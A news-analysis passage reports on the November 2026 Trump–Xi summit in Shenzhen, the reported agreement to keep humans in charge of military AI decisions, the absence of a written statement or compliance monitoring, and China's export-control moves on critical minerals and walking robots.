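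Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump told NBC that both thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails", but that they "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The next day, Bessent said the presidents had agreed that a human should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should never launch a major military action by itself.

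No written statement from the summit includes that agreement. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* points out that the Chinese foreign ministry's account mentions preventing AI security risks and keeping the technology under human control, but not limits on military systems. Xi had already agreed with President Biden in 2024 that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The new understanding is broader, but TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

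If both governments keep the agreement, it could make an accidental war less likely. But a president who wanted to use AI to dominate China could still approve an attack himself, so a hostile government could accept the agreement as easily as a benign one.

China's clearest conciliatory step in November was to extend, on the 24th, its suspension of export curbs on gallium, germanium and antimony, which chipmakers and arms manufacturers need. Zhou Mi, a researcher at the commerce ministry, told The Straits Times that China was "having some patience" while it waited to see how Washington would act, and still had many options. The extension upheld a trade truce and was not a response to any American restraint in AI. On 30 November China announced export controls on certain walking robots, and restrictions on selected AI products are to follow, according to *Trump-Xi-Gipfel in Miami* (2026).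 Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami on 14 and 15 December and are expected to discuss AI regulation.
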